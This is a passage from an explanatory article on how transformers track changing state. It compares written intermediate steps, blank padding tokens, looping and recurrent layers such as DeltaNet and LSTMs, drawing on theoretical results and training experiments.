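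Both methods worked somewhat beyond the training length. With 14 relations, the first model still had the right entity after each step. On longer inputs, the stored state became less reliable in both models, as did the signal that selected the next relation in the first model. The models rarely corrected mistakes, so errors built up, much as they do in written chains.

*Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?* (2026) describes a less successful attempt to train a looped transformer on the eight ways of rotating or flipping a square. Training was meant to progress from 2 updates to 4, 8 and 16, but the model never reached the 98% accuracy required to move up. It also got about one more position right per loop. The paper excludes this single training run from its main evidence.

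### Why blank tokens are not enough

Another proposal is to add blank tokens, such as a row of dots, before the answer. The model can process blanks all at once, which makes them faster than written steps but also means they add no depth.

In a shell game, a transformer can merge the first two swaps at one blank position, filled with a dot, and the next two at another. It can't merge those results until the next layer, however many blanks there are. Feeding a dot back in gives the model no new information because the dot is always the same, whereas the content of a written token depends on what the model has just computed.

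*Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) proves that with polynomially many blanks, idealised transformers of fixed depth can solve exactly the problems in TC0. If they also loop a number of times proportional to log n, the class grows to TC1, where circuits can have logarithmic depth. TC1 contains NC1, so it includes the S5 word problem. *Looped Transformers* (2026) describes blanks as providing workspace and looping as providing sequential depth.

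Blank tokens, such as dots, may not even help with parity, which is in TC0. Amiri and colleagues prove that a transformer with hard attention needs a number of dots that grows faster than any polynomial in the input length. When they trained transformers, dots helped much less than running totals, even when there were many more dots than input bits.

### Position encodings and the order of training

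Writing out intermediate steps doesn't guarantee length generalisation. The transformers in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* scored close to chance at twice the training length even when they wrote out every running total. They may have failed partly because they couldn't find the right place in the text. The main model follows GPT-2's design, which learns a separate vector for each position, and a longer input puts the written totals at positions that have no trained vector.

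A different position encoding can help, as rotary encoding did on StateBench's easier problems. PaTH attention goes further by making the encoding depend on the tokens between two positions, using the same kind of matrix as DeltaNet. According to Mozer and colleagues, it can track states that ordinary transformers can't, but it hardly avoids recurrence, and they classify it as a recurrent architecture.

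Starting with short examples doesn't seem to be enough by itself. In one condition, *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* filled the training set with the shortest strings first. The transformer that wrote out totals needed 824 strings to learn parity for up to ten bits. There are 1,020 strings of two to nine bits, and setting aside a fifth for validation left about 816 for training. The transformer therefore apparently learned the ten-bit case only once the training set included some ten-bit strings. An LSTM that gave the running total at each bit needed seven strings, none longer than three bits.

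*Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) reports better results when transformers write out intermediate steps, though the results depend on the task. On some tasks, exactly one update leads from any state to any other, as when turning a dial. Transformers trained on short chains of such updates were almost perfect at much longer lengths. On other tasks, many updates have the same effect on the tracked state. For example, when following one ball among five cups, 24 different reorderings move the ball from cup 1 to cup 2. On these tasks, transformers generalised only to a constant multiple of the training length.

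After several rounds of a curriculum, the model did as well on the harder tasks as on the easier ones. In each round, it labelled examples twice as long as those it had trained on, then trained on its own answers. This approach relies on the model already being accurate at double its training length, since otherwise it would learn from its own mistakes.

### Turning tracking into retrieval

Mozer and colleagues argue that transformers do well in practice despite these limits largely because transformers can reread the whole input. Many tracking problems then become retrieval problems. For example, early recurrent networks had trouble holding one bit of information over a long sequence, but a transformer can look it up. The state can also often be split into parts, so a model looking for the key in a box story can ignore every sentence about the watch.

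Models did this in one of Rezaee and colleagues' experiments, a task about people standing on a line. The models did better when people moved by a number of steps than when they swapped places, even though tracking steps requires arithmetic. In their written reasoning, the models collected one person's moves from across the story and added them up, as in 5 + 3 − 2 = 6. They couldn't do this with swaps, because where a person ends up depends on where the others are.

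Mozer and colleagues still think that models need recurrence, partly because a transformer may work out a fact in its upper layers, where the lower layers can't use it when processing later words. In their example, Fred takes the day off, gets out his fishing pole and drives to the bank. Gemini 2.5 Flash treated this as a river bank when asked about footwear, but then answered that Fred would probably find a cash machine there. In Gemma 2, the word's meaning became clear only in deeper layers, so the early layers at later words could use only an ambiguous representation of "bank". Newer models are much less likely to make this mistake.

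Their other main argument is that written steps are inefficient. The steps can carry the state forward, but they take up time and context space for facts that people keep track of without effort. Readers of a novel, for example, don't have to keep reminding themselves how two characters are related.

They also argue that looping doesn't allow indefinite tracking, because each update still pushes the state higher in the stack. This is true for a fixed number of loops, or for updates that can't be merged, but the log n result for finite-state problems is an exception. DeltaNet with the wider eigenvalue range is a similar exception to their claim that full state tracking requires training step by step, and they list it among the promising directions. Their other suggestions include updating a recurrent state once per sentence instead of once per token, and adding recurrence only late in training.

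### Written steps compared with recurrent layers

To settle the efficiency argument, researchers would have to compare written steps and recurrent layers on the same task with the same amount of computation. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* comes closest, but it measures training data and accuracy, not computation. With each model trained in the format that suited it best, the transformer needed about 1,700 examples to learn to add as many as 20 numbers modulo 5, while the LSTM needed 80 and the unrestricted state-space layer needed 10. Only the recurrent models also handled longer inputs.

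By a rough count, recurrent layers also need fewer sequential steps when there are many updates. To track 1,000 swaps of five cups, a transformer that writes one token per cup after each swap has to generate 5,000 tokens, one after another. A DeltaNet layer updates its state while reading the input, and a parallel scan can combine the 1,000 updates in about ten rounds. But the recurrent layer runs on every token of every text, while a transformer can save written steps for the problems that need them. Written steps also require no change to the architecture, so developers can use them with transformers they have already trained.
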